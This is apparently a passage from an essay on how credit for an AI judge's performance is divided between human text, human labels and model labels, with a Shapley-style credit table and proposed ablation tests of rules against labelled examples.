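| Contributor | Credit with two contributors | Credit with human text included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | – | 15 |
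| Human labels | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Model labels | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

People's share of the credit depends mainly on who or what is listed as a contributor. With the same experimental results, it rises from 54 to 85 per cent if text written by people counts as human judgement. It would fall again if computer chips were listed as a fourth contributor.

*AME* (2026) credits earlier contributors by passing Shapley-style credit back through the stages of a generative AI system and reducing it with distance. It calibrates the reduction using data on how people perceive the contributions. This could help people agree on payments, but it can't show how much worse a judge would be without a particular contribution.

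The objection is weaker for particular pieces of past judgement, because researchers can remove many of them. They can delete the criteria from a prompt, choose the prompt without human labels, or compare a judge before and after training on human preferences. The *LLMAdBench* experiment with advertising preferences, described at the start, made the last comparison.

Such tests matter most when a developer wants to use a judge on a new kind of task or under new rules. The human judgement the model learned in training may not cover these, or may be out of date, as Anthropic's older harmlessness labels were. The developer could write the new rules, have people label a few hundred examples, and test the judge with the rules alone, with the labelled examples alone, with both and with neither. If the rules alone are enough, the people who wrote them have already contributed most of what the judge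 needs. If agreement improves only with the examples, the raters are adding something that the rules and the model's earlier training left out.
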